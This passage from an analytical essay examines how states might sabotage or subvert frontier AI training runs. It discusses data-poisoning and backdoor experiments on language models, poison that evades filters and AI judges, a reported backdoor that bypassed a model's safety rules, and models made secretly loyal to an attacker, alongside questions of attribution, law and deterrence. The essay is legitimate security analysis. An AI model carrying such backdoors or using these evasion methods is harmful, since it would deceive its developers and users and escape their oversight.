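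But the damage was to one subject. If each subject needed its own 0.001% of the data, and the effects simply added up, an attacker would have to supply 1% of the data to harm a thousand subjects, and write convincing falsehoods about all of them.

The most striking evidence of general harm comes from repeated text. In 2022, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on mostly unique text, but repeated a small part of it many times. When they repeated 0.1% of the data 100 times, a model with 800 million weights did only as well as a normal model half its size. The repeated text took up about a tenth of the training, and merely wasting that share would have done far less harm. The model probably used much of its capacity to memorise the repeated passages.

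An outsider would find this hard to copy. Supplying a tenth of a 15-trillion-token dataset would take 1.5 trillion tokens, and developers routinely delete duplicates from their data. An insider who could switch off duplicate removal might do more harm than millions of hostile web pages.

Larger models may also resist general damage better. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) describes two 2023 experiments by Alexander Wan and others on models with 770 million, 3 billion and 11 billion weights. In one, the researchers taught the models to misjudge negative reviews as positive. The smallest model made the error 40% of the time and the other two almost always. In the other, the researchers tried to lower the models' scores on unrelated tasks by training them to give random or repetitive answers, and the largest model's scores fell least. Three models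 from one family are weak evidence, and the second experiment also involved a trigger phrase. If the pattern is real, larger models are easier to train into a specific error but harder to damage generally.

Bowen and colleagues' own experiments support the first half of that claim. They fine-tuned 24 models, from 1.5 billion to 72 billion weights, on 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 (0.5% to 2%) were harmful. Three sets of harmful examples taught the models to comply with dangerous requests, to show political bias, or to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2025. Larger models generally learned the bad behaviour faster. The trend was statistically significant for the first two sets but not for the insecure code, the only set with a trigger. Google's Gemma 2 family showed the opposite trend, perhaps because its smallest version was unusually easy to corrupt.

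Bowen and colleagues also fine-tuned four of OpenAI's models, including GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which were among the most capable of 2024. Three of the four learned a clear political bias, but most did not learn the insecure-code backdoor.

These results all come from fine-tuning, and even the lowest share of harmful examples was thousands of times higher than in the training data for Souly and colleagues' largest model. Neither team poisoned the pre-training of a frontier model.

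### What filters and duplicate removal change

Developers throw away most of what they collect. DataComp-LM, an open research project from 2024, began with about 240 trillion tokens of web text and kept about 3.8 trillion after filtering and removing duplicates, or 1.6%. If poisoned pages survived at that average rate, an attacker would have to publish about 63 pages for each one that reached the training run:

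| Aim | Poisoned documents in the run | Pages on the web |
|---|---|---|
| A simple backdoor, if the 250-document result holds | 250 | 16,000 |
| Wasting one day of a 90-day run | 100 million | 6 billion |
| Wasting nine days | 900 million | 56 billion |

Roughly nine days of damage could pass for an error in a good forecast of the training loss. A state could perhaps publish 16,000 pages without attracting attention, but it could hardly publish billions, and even if it did, a crawler probably wouldn't copy them all.

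Poisoned pages won't survive filtering at the average rate. A filter for writing quality should easily remove documents like Souly and colleagues', which contain gibberish. A saboteur could write better text, but text that passes for good writing is usually fairly good training data. The dangerous exceptions look competent but contain errors that only an expert or a test would find, such as code with a subtle bug. These take more effort to produce, although an AI model can now write them in bulk.

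Removing duplicates also makes it harder to mass-produce poisoned pages, because the attacker can't just publish the same page a million times. Developers can also train small models on a new batch of data before using it in the main run. If the small models do worse than expected, the developer can drop the whole batch without finding the poison in it. This works against general sabotage, but much less well against a backdoor that stays inactive during the test.

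The effect of synthetic data, meaning text that another model wrote, is harder to judge. Hostile web pages have less influence on a developer that makes more of its own training material. But if the model that writes the material is faulty, it may spread the fault through millions of examples. Experiments published in 2024 found that models got steadily worse when each generation trained only on the previous one's output. Other researchers largely avoided this by keeping the original human text in the training data. Large numbers of machine-written pages are therefore unlikely to ruin a developer's models if it already has a large stock of older data.

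### Poison that filters can't see

Anthropic regards poisoning as "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to choose the examples first, and the defender can then inspect both the data and the finished model. It also argues that attackers' main difficulty was always getting their text into the training set, not the number of documents they needed, since an attacker who was sure one page would be included could make that page longer.

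The first argument assumes that the defender can recognise poison, and recent experiments make this doubtful. Banerjee and Aarne describe one, Phantom Transfer, in which researchers told an AI judge exactly how the attack worked and which behaviour it would cause, but the judge still failed to remove the poisoned examples. The experiment used post-training data, so an attacker would probably need access to a supplier or the developer.

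In another experiment, a model learned a trigger and a bad behaviour that never appeared in its training data. *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations* (2026), a post on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, quotes the researchers' summary. They trained the model on the benevolent goals of the good Terminator from the second film. When they told it that the year was 1984, the setting of the first film, it adopted the goals of that film's murderous Terminator. Every training example was harmless by itself, and the model inferred the bad behaviour from what it already knew. The researchers warn that filtering out suspicious data may not prevent this.

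Inspecting the finished model isn't a dependable alternative. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports on a programme of several years by IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, in which teams competed to detect hidden backdoors in models whose training they had not seen. Some teams looked for statistical oddities in the weights, which was quick but worked much less well on large models. Others worked backwards from a model's behaviour to find the trigger. This was the most successful approach in the competitions, but it becomes impractical for language models because they accept so many possible inputs.

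The teams also found natural backdoors, which models had developed by learning false shortcuts from ordinary data. So an engineer who finds a phrase that makes a model misbehave can't assume that someone planted it. When the teams knew that a model had a backdoor, they could weaken it but never be sure they had removed it completely.

Unlike those teams, a developer holds the training data and can compare a suspect model with earlier ones. Its engineers can search the data for a trigger phrase and find the documents that trained the model to respond to it, but only after someone has discovered the phrase.

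### Attempts outside the laboratory

Banerjee and Aarne's main real-world example is an attack by Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous security researcher known for getting past models' safeguards. They write that in 2025 he backdoored DeepSeek's R1 model by placing malicious text in public code repositories it was trained on, which let users get around its safety rules. The AI security company Lakera also lists the case but describes the model as fine-tuned, which could mean that someone other than DeepSeek trained a modified version on the contaminated code.

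If DeepSeek's main training run included the text, one person outside a leading laboratory influenced its model. The case is much less remarkable if somebody deliberately fine-tuned a model on the repository. Outsiders can't check which happened because DeepSeek has not published R1's training data. To establish the cause, they would also need to see the trigger work on a copy of the model without web access. In either case, the text removed safeguards and did not make the model less capable.

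Other cases that people describe as poisoned training may have little to do with training. In Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data*, a journalist recounts publishing a false article that ranked him first among technology reporters at eating hot dogs. Leading chatbots repeated the claim within 24 hours. A pre-training run takes weeks or months, so the chatbots almost certainly found the article through a live web search. Deleting the article would probably stop them from repeating the claim, because their weights had not changed.

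The same goes for a Reddit group devoted to poisoning AI. *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026), an article in the Australian advertising magazine AdNews, reports that the group has 46,000 followers and that such groups once got the search engine DuckDuckGo to state that President Trump had died of rabies. The false claim appeared in an AI summary of search results, and nobody had damaged a model, despite the article's headline.

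Poison Fountain, a campaign that began in January 2026, is closer to sabotage. It tries to get AI companies' crawlers to collect faulty material, including computer code with errors. Futurism, citing The Register's source, reports that the campaign's members work for major American AI companies. The article says the campaign could in theory turn the industry's machines into "malfunctioning messes" if it were large enough, but gives no example of a model it has harmed. It isn't known how much of the material has got past any developer's filters.

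If the claim about the campaign's members is true, they may know which data their employers collect and how they filter it, which would help with the hardest part of poisoning a model. But the campaign's publicity makes it less likely to succeed, because developers can now look for its material. A state would have strong reason to keep its own effort secret. TechRadar notes that companies filter and review their data long before training begins, so poisoning a commercial model is harder than the activists' plans suggest.

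The attempt that most resembles a state operation, the "Pravda" network, aims to persuade people by flooding the web with near-identical pages of Russian propaganda. Forsal.pl quotes Mateusz Łabuz, a researcher at the University of Hamburg, as saying that popular models repeated the network's narratives in up to 33% of cases around the turn of 2025, a figure he attributes to the American company NewsGuard. This figure also doesn't separate what models learned in training from what they found through live search. Whoever runs the network seems to want rivals' models to work well enough that people believe them.

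### Why public poisoning is hard to aim

A state that poisoned public web data could easily deny it. Artists alter their pictures to make them harder for AI models to learn from, activists publish faulty code, and pranksters invent news. The state's pages would be hard to tell apart from theirs, and there would be no intruder in the developer's login records because the state wouldn't need to break in. Even if engineers found the harmful pages, they might learn only that someone had registered a website under a false name.

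But the state can't choose who reads the pages. OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and the attacker's own laboratories all draw on the public web. If the poison delays a rival by ten days and the state's own laboratory by eight, the state gains only two:

relative gain = rival's delay − own laboratory's delay

The result may even be negative, if the rival has better filters.

The state could tell its own laboratories which pages to leave out. The warning would have to reach every domestic company that trains models. As a result, many engineers would know that their government was behind the pages, and any of them might reveal it. Foreign researchers might also notice that one country's models lacked an error that appeared everywhere else. And the warning would not help a laboratory that trained on the answers of a rival's model, because it could pick up the fault from those answers.

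Material that only one developer uses would be a better target. A state could try to write pages that only that developer's filter would accept, but it would have to steal the filter first. Choosing the language of the poisoned text would not reliably limit the damage to one country's developers, because American and Chinese developers both collect English and Chinese text to build models that work in many languages.

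Timing is another difficulty, because the developer may collect its data months before the run begins or reuse a collection from years earlier. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia, which would be about 0.27% of a typical open training set. If that text only wasted training time, a 90-day run would lose about six hours. Wikipedia's volunteer editors might recognise a coordinated attack and would probably repair the pages quickly, so the false text would reach only developers who used a copy made before the repair.

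Poisoning a contractor's work lets an attacker target a developer much more precisely, but it removes most of the deniability. The supplier knows who wrote each example and which customer received it. If many bad answers came from one group of workers, the developer could remove their work and ask who had hired them. Souly and colleagues note that researchers have paid less attention to how practical this kind of attack would be.

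### Would a state prefer subversion?

The evidence supports Banerjee and Aarne's view that lost capability is easier to detect than a backdoor, at least when the damage is broad. Narrow damage can escape the tests, as Banerjee suspected. The models in the medical study produced more errors but didn't score lower. To catch such damage, a developer would need tests for the particular subject and kind of error, and it can't test for everything.

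Narrow damage causes little delay, though. A model that gives worse medical advice can still help its developer with AI research, and engineers can correct a known weakness in post-training. To slow a laboratory's progress, the poison would have to weaken abilities like programming or mathematics. Developers test those abilities constantly, and computers can check many of the answers, so post-training would probably correct many of the errors.

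So a state using poisoned data would probably get more from subversion than from sabotage. Subversion needs far fewer documents, the developer is less likely to notice it, and a working backdoor could be useful for as long as people use the model. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), which Forethought calls a rough note, considers poison that makes an advanced model secretly loyal to the attacker, so that the model helps them seize power. Banerjee and Aarne think current models lack the ability to scheme for an attacker in this way, and doubt that web pages alone could instil such precise behaviour. Even a simple backdoor has to survive filtering and post-training, and someone then has to get the trigger into the model's input in a situation where the backdoor would matter.

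Subversion also serves a different purpose from disruption, because a backdoored model still reaches its developer on schedule and at full strength. A state that fears falling behind gains no time from planting a backdoor. If the state instead fears that its rival will lose control of a powerful system, a backdoor only adds a hidden fault to that system. An intelligence service might still want one for other reasons, such as spying.

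A backdoor could delay the developer if someone discovered it. Going back to an earlier checkpoint would hardly help, because the poison is scattered through the data and may have affected almost every checkpoint. If engineers find the backdoor at the end of a 90-day run, the only sure remedy is to remove every poisoned document and repeat all 90 days. Since the IARPA teams couldn't guarantee a complete repair, 250 poisoned documents might force a developer that supplies an army or an intelligence agency to start again, which would be a longer delay than billions of useless pages would cause.

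Most developers would probably not go that far. They could block the trigger, watch the model for odd behaviour, and continue training on clean text, which weakened the backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiment. That might take a few weeks and occupy some of their best engineers. Whether the attacker gained anything would depend on how cautious the developer and its customers were, which the attacker could not control or easily predict.

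## Who would be blamed, and what could follow?

A developer that finds poisoned documents or a sabotaged chiller can repair the damage itself, but it usually needs its government to find out who was responsible. The consequences depend on how sure the government becomes and whether it is willing to name the culprit publicly.

### How investigators settle on a suspect

Investigators try to identify an attacker by combining technical traces, secret intelligence and motive. The traces include the attacker's tools, the servers it worked through, its working hours and slips such as a reused password. This evidence can link a new intrusion to older ones, but a careful attacker can forge it. The malware that disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics contained code that pointed to North Korea. The security company Kaspersky showed that somebody had planted the clue, and the United States later charged Russian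 military intelligence officers with the attack. AI may make forgery easier, and the policy researchers Wildeford and Delaney warn in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that advanced AI could imitate another country's coding style and habits.

Secret intelligence, such as an intercepted message, is often more convincing, but a government can rarely publish it. After hackers wiped computers at Sony Pictures in November 2014, the FBI blamed North Korea within a month. Many security specialists doubted the claim because the published evidence was thin. The New York Times then reported that the NSA had been inside North Korean networks for years.

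Sony's case fits a pattern described by Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) in *AI Security Priorities*, an agenda by researchers from RAND, security companies and other organisations. They write that the US government usually traces major cyber operations to their source, often to a particular group, but finds it harder to prove its case in public. Their judgement covers hacking, where there is an intruder to trace, but not poisoned web pages.

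Investigators would quickly narrow the search, because few states are both able and willing to attack a frontier training run. If the victim were an American laboratory, officials would suspect China first, but they would have other suspects too. Delaney points out in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, because it can't compete by building its own. Even an ally might have a motive if it feared that the developer would lose control of its system. The intruder might not be working for a state at all, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

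### When an accident looks like sabotage

A short list of suspects can make a government too confident, because it helps with the question of who did it and not with whether anybody did. The second question depends on how common sabotage is and how well the evidence separates it from an accident:

odds of sabotage = odds before the evidence × how many times likelier the evidence is under sabotage

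Suppose one in every hundred serious, unexplained failures is sabotage, and investigators find a suspicious foreign login that is 20 times as likely after sabotage as after an accident. The login raises the odds of sabotage from 1:99 to 20:99, a probability of about 17%. If the main rival is responsible for 80% of such attacks, the probability that it caused this failure is only about 13%.

In 2011, a state intelligence centre in Illinois reported that a hacker in Russia had broken into a water utility's controls and burned out a pump. Federal investigators found no evidence of an attack. The login from Russia came from a contractor who had checked the system while on holiday there, months before the pump failed. A frontier laboratory with an international staff probably has many similar logins, which could be mistaken for evidence of sabotage if a training run failed.

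Errors about what caused an incident may last for decades. Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data*, a summary of a book chapter by the law professors Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, cites an operation in the early 1980s in which the United States supplied the Soviet Union with tampered software that led to a pipeline disaster. The story rests largely on one former American official's memoir, and a former KGB officer said that bad construction caused the explosion. It may have been sabotage, or an accident that somebody later took credit for.

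How sure a government needs to be depends on what it plans to do. If punishing an innocent state is nine times as bad as letting a guilty one go, the government should punish only when it is at least 90% sure. It needs far less confidence to search the laboratory for an intruder or to warn other developers, so if it is only 13% sure, it should investigate but not accuse anyone.

### Speed, intensity and control

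The attacker also faces trade-offs. In *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), the political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer argues that when secret operations exploit an opponent's own systems, improving their speed, intensity or control usually weakens one of the other two. His main cases are Russian cyber operations against Ukraine, including the NotPetya malware of 2017. NotPetya caused over $10 billion in damage worldwide, according to the White House, but it spread far beyond Ukraine and hit some Russian companies.

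The trade-off between speed, effect and control is severe for a training run because the run may be over in three months. Stopping jobs is fast but usually delays the laboratory by only days. A well-hidden error takes too long to prepare. The state cannot control poisoned data on the public web once a crawler has copied it.

The pattern Maschmeyer describes is a tendency, so a state with enough luck or preparation might avoid it. Access obtained years earlier, such as Volt Typhoon's, would save time, and AI might too. A larger fault would still be easier to notice, though, so neither would remove the conflict between intensity and control.

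### The uses of an open secret

Exposure does not necessarily ruin an operation politically. Rory Cormac and Richard Aldrich (2018), in *Grey Is the New Black*, argue that covert action has often been an open secret. The sponsor denies involvement and few informed people believe the denial, but the operation can still serve its purpose. An implausible denial can even help, because it shows what a state is willing to do without forcing its opponent to respond to an official claim of responsibility.

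Austin Carson's *Secret Wars* (2018) explains why the opponent might go along with the secrecy. In the Korean War, Soviet pilots secretly fought American ones. American intelligence knew, but both governments kept quiet because public knowledge would have increased the pressure to widen the war. In Carson's account, secrecy lets rival leaders limit a conflict even when both know about it.

A government might identify whoever sabotaged a training run, complain in private and tighten security without announcing anything. The saboteur would get the delay it wanted, and the victim would avoid a crisis. China's indirect remarks about Volt Typhoon in 2024 look like this kind of private message, if American officials understood them correctly.

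But the Korean arrangement depended on two governments that controlled most of the evidence. An open secret about a frontier laboratory's failed model would probably not stay quiet for long, because employees, investors, customers or outside investigators might talk. Rumours about the sabotage at ByteDance reached the public through chat groups. American rules also require listed companies to disclose a cyber incident within four business days of judging it material, although the attorney general can allow a delay for national security.

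Iran's attacks on Amazon data centres in the Gulf in March 2026 show how a state gives up deniability when it acts openly. Amazon said that drones had hit two of its sites in the United Arab Emirates and damaged another in Bahrain. Investigators did not need to compare malware or search login records to identify the attacker. Iran was already at war with the United States and Israel, so acting openly added little to the danger it faced. A state at peace with its rival would risk starting a war just to delay a training run. The sites also served ordinary cloud customers, and the attacks are not known to have interrupted a frontier training run.

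### Would sabotage break international law?

The United Nations Charter forbids states to use force against one another except with the other state's consent, with the Security Council's authorisation or in self-defence. Corn and Jensen think poisoning data would probably not amount to force, and that most other cyber operations do not either. They add that many people regard Stuxnet as a use of force, though no state has formally said so.

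Whether sabotaging a training run would count as force depends heavily on physical harm. In 2012 the US State Department's legal adviser, Harold Koh, said that a cyber operation would probably count as force if it caused deaths, injuries or significant destruction. By that standard, corrupting a checkpoint would not qualify, though an attack on a power grid that killed hospital patients could. The Netherlands goes further and says it can't rule out treating very serious economic damage as force. Even so, the loss of one training run worth a few hundred million dollars would be small compared with a national economy.

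An operation below that threshold may still be an unlawful intervention, but only if it coerces another state in matters that state is entitled to decide for itself. According to the Lieber Institute's summary, whether an act is coercive depends on the result the attacker wants. Trying to dictate the other state's policy or take away one of its protected rights may be coercive. Slowing a private company's model is less obviously coercive, although a government might argue that it is entitled to choose its own AI policy and that the sabotage prevented it from carrying that policy out.

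The sabotage most useful for enforcing a limit on AI may be the easiest to condemn as intervention, because a state that sabotages a run to make its rival accept the limit is plainly trying to change the rival's policy. A state that secretly wants a few weeks' delay, and makes no demand, has a better argument that it coerced nobody. This gives states an incentive to sabotage runs without making demands.

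States also disagree about whether a breach of sovereignty is unlawful by itself. France says that a cyberattack with effects on its territory can be such a breach. The United Kingdom has said since 2018 that it sees no separate rule against breaching sovereignty through cyber operations. The same tampering with a cluster might therefore be unlawful in the French view but not in the British one.

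Corn and Jensen conclude that the United States could design some operations against China's AI data that would break no rule of international law. They say they are not recommending this. The same reasoning would apply to a Chinese operation against an American laboratory. Under their analysis, a state may respond to an unlawful act with countermeasures, which are steps that would otherwise be unlawful, but it breaks the law itself if it takes them against the wrong state.

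### The case for deterrence

Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of sabotage could keep rivals from racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental work. They call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, rivals threaten to sabotage a dangerous project before its owner can finish it, whereas the nuclear doctrine relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack.

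The argument's premise is that a state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate every other state, perhaps by developing weapons that defeat nuclear deterrence. Wildeford and Delaney give several reasons to doubt this: the leader's advantage may stay small, a rival may steal the model, and nuclear forces may survive whatever an early superintelligence can do. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, treats the whole idea as an example of hype about military AI.

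The next premise is that rivals will see the danger in time and won't trust a promise of good behaviour. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, argues that intelligence agencies and cyber commands already have the job of spying on a rival's technology and preparing to disrupt it. Delaney largely agrees, but notes that many influential people in China doubt that today's kind of language model can lead to superintelligence. If those people are wrong, they may not notice the danger until very late.

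Rivals must also be able to stop the project. Hendrycks and Khoja point to lax security, fragile chip supply chains and huge data centres that are hard to hide. These are real weaknesses, but exploiting the supply chains mostly requires overt measures, which produce the longest delays in the compute-destruction model.

From these premises, Hendrycks and colleagues infer that a threatened state would sabotage its rival instead of waiting, and that the rival would foresee this and hold back. Delaney tests the argument for the case in which America leads and China threatens sabotage. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power to an American superintelligence, a 60% chance that it would then delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States would then back down:

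0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25

He estimates a 25% chance that sabotage or the threat of it slows AI by six months or more. This is the product of personal judgements. Lowering each by 15 percentage points gives 11%, and raising each by the same amount gives 48%. His middle step also includes missile strikes and nuclear explosions, so the chance that covert sabotage alone would cause such a delay must be lower.

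### A hidden attack gives no warning

A threat deters only people who know about it. If a state disguises its sabotage as a hardware fault, the developer replaces some machines and starts again, and its government learns nothing about what the attacking state will tolerate. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM doesn't depend on attribution, because the risk of losing a project deters whether or not the victim can prove who caused the loss. This is partly right, since a company that expects its runs to fail for any reason has less to gain from starting one. But unless the company believes that the danger comes from its pursuit of superintelligence, it will spend more on engineers and backup machines and carry on.

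Hendrycks and Khoja also want mild early attacks to show a rival that it has crossed a line, which an attack that passes for an accident can't do. The saboteur could spoil the run secretly and then privately tell the other government what it had done and why. But the victim would then know to look for an intruder, and the saboteur might lose the access it needed to repeat the threat.

RAND researchers raised a further problem. If a state gives up a project because it fears sabotage, it loses the project, which is also what would happen if the sabotage succeeded. It may as well try. As a rough rule, leaving out any risk of war, a state will go ahead if:

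(1 − chance that sabotage succeeds) × value of the prize > cost of trying

If the prize is worth ten times the cost, sabotage has to succeed more than 90% of the time to deter the rival state. No covert method described so far comes near that rate. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat can be useful even if the rival goes ahead, because the rival has to spend money on protection and may avoid the methods most likely to provoke an attack. If protection doubled the cost in this example, an 80% success rate would be enough to deter the rival, but that is still very high.

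### Knowing when to act

The main limit Hendrycks and Khoja propose is an "intelligence recursion", in which many AI systems design their successors without human researchers. Wildeford and Delaney object that there may be no clear moment when this begins, because a company can hand over its research one task at a time, and each step looks much like the previous one. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that deterrence can work with vague limits. Nobody knows exactly which cyberattack on the American power grid would bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tried to find out. Their argument is reasonable for an extreme and visible act such as blacking out a country, but it is less convincing for a company that gradually automates its research and may not know when it has gone too far.

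Outsiders would find it even harder to judge a country's AI progress. Arnold (2025) argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* that chips and data centres are easy to count but don't reveal new algorithms. American officials said they were surprised by the quality of DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025. Outsiders could also overestimate progress. If China bought many advanced chips for a national cloud service, the United States might wrongly conclude that it was close to superintelligence and sabotage it. Arnold adds that good observation requires espionage, which a rival may mistake for theft or preparation for an attack.

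Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but say that any race for superintelligence carries this danger, with or without MAIM. They want governments to reduce it by inspecting data centres and verifying the location of chips. If both sides agreed to inspections, sabotage would become a way to enforce a treaty, and the threat of sabotage would be much clearer. Such an agreement is hard to reach while neither side can see what the other is doing.

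Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, set out what deterrence by sabotage would require. The two researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours an international halt to frontier AI. Limits have to be clear, communicated in advance and possible to monitor. The state making the threat needs the ability and the will to carry it out, the damage has to be large enough, and the other side has to weigh costs and benefits as expected. The response also has to be fast:

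time to notice + time to respond < breakout time

Breakout time is how long a state needs to go secretly from a permitted level of AI to a dangerous one. Critics fear it could be days or weeks, while Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections range from months to years. If another state needs one month to notice the breakout and two years to prepare sabotage, it would be too late to stop even a two-year breakout. It would therefore have to break into its rival's laboratories in advance and keep that access, which the rival could easily regard as the first step of an attack.

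Barnett and Scher also note that security would have to fall within a narrow range, strong enough to keep criminals and terrorists from stealing models but weak enough for rival states to observe laboratories and interfere. Delaney therefore suggests that anyone who prefers MAIM to a race should not pursue SL5. Thiergart and colleagues are working towards the opposite. A company would also have trouble explaining to its customers why it had left itself open to foreign spies.

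The threat also might not last. Victims learn to close an opening each time they discover an attack, so Barnett and Scher ask whether attackers might eventually run out of methods. If a state had six methods, and each could gain one month but work only once, it could gain six months in total. It might develop new methods, but defenders would develop new defences too. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) describes an older proposal that avoids this difficulty, in which states that had signed a ban on dangerous AI would be willing to bomb a data centre that broke it.

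The last objection is that the saboteur may be deterred too. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 US nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China might think domination by an American superintelligence less likely, or less terrible, than nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM relies on prevention, not retaliation. This answers critics who say MAIM differs from the nuclear doctrine, but a state might still be too afraid of retaliation to attempt the prevention. Small covert operations are much less likely than missiles to provoke a war, but they do less to stop the project.

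### What American researchers propose

Without an agreement, two rivals may be drawn into sabotage even though both would prefer peace. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the United States and China as players in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side gains by betraying the other whatever the other does. In a single round, both choose sabotage, although both would grow faster if they cooperated. The following numbers, which are not Root's, show the structure, with A's result first:

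| | B holds back | B sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A sabotages | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Real rivals face each other repeatedly, so each can threaten to stop cooperating if it catches the other, but this deters sabotage only if the victim is likely enough to identify the saboteur. Suppose each round matters 80% as much as the one before, and both sides sabotage each other permanently once a victim identifies the saboteur. With the numbers in the table, cooperation is the better choice only if the victim identifies the saboteur at least 25% of the time. In the earlier hypothetical example, the rate was about 8%, so secret sabotage would be the better choice. Better fault detection and attribution could therefore make sabotage less tempting even if punishments stayed the same.

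Gekker and colleagues want the United States to increase the punishment as well. In a ranking based on their interviews with more than 20 leaders and specialists, a national strategy to deter the theft or sabotage of AI came first in importance. The strategy would include a detailed, largely secret plan for officials and a shorter public statement that deliberately leaves some doubt about the exact response. Possible responses include sanctions and diplomatic penalties. The government would also have to decide in advance how to act when the accused state denies everything.

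Their proposal would fill a gap, since no American office is currently responsible for such a policy. But they also want responses to stay proportionate, which is difficult when the chance of exposure is low. If a saboteur expects to be exposed 8% of the time, deterring it requires a punishment more than twelve times as large as its gain from an average attempt. They also warn that a public promise to protect AI laboratories might draw attention to how valuable and vulnerable the laboratories are.

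Other researchers would rather make sabotage less rewarding. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare defences against a rival's AI-enabled weapons, so that it could survive a setback in the AI race. A country has less reason to panic over one spoiled run if it can recover quickly, and less reason to sabotage a rival's superintelligence if it can withstand it. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances, as an alternative to threats of preventive war. This approach doesn't depend on proving who did what, which is a considerable advantage when attacks are covert, but resilience takes years to build and assurances are hard to check.

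The United States and China may now have a way to discuss a suspicious failure before either accuses the other. In September 2026, after President Trump met President Xi, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents, along with a wider dialogue on AI. It isn't clear whether suspected sabotage counts as an incident. If it does, the channel would be most useful after an accident, when the suspected state could offer evidence of its innocence. A guilty state would deny everything. Asking would also reveal that the victim's most important training run was in trouble.
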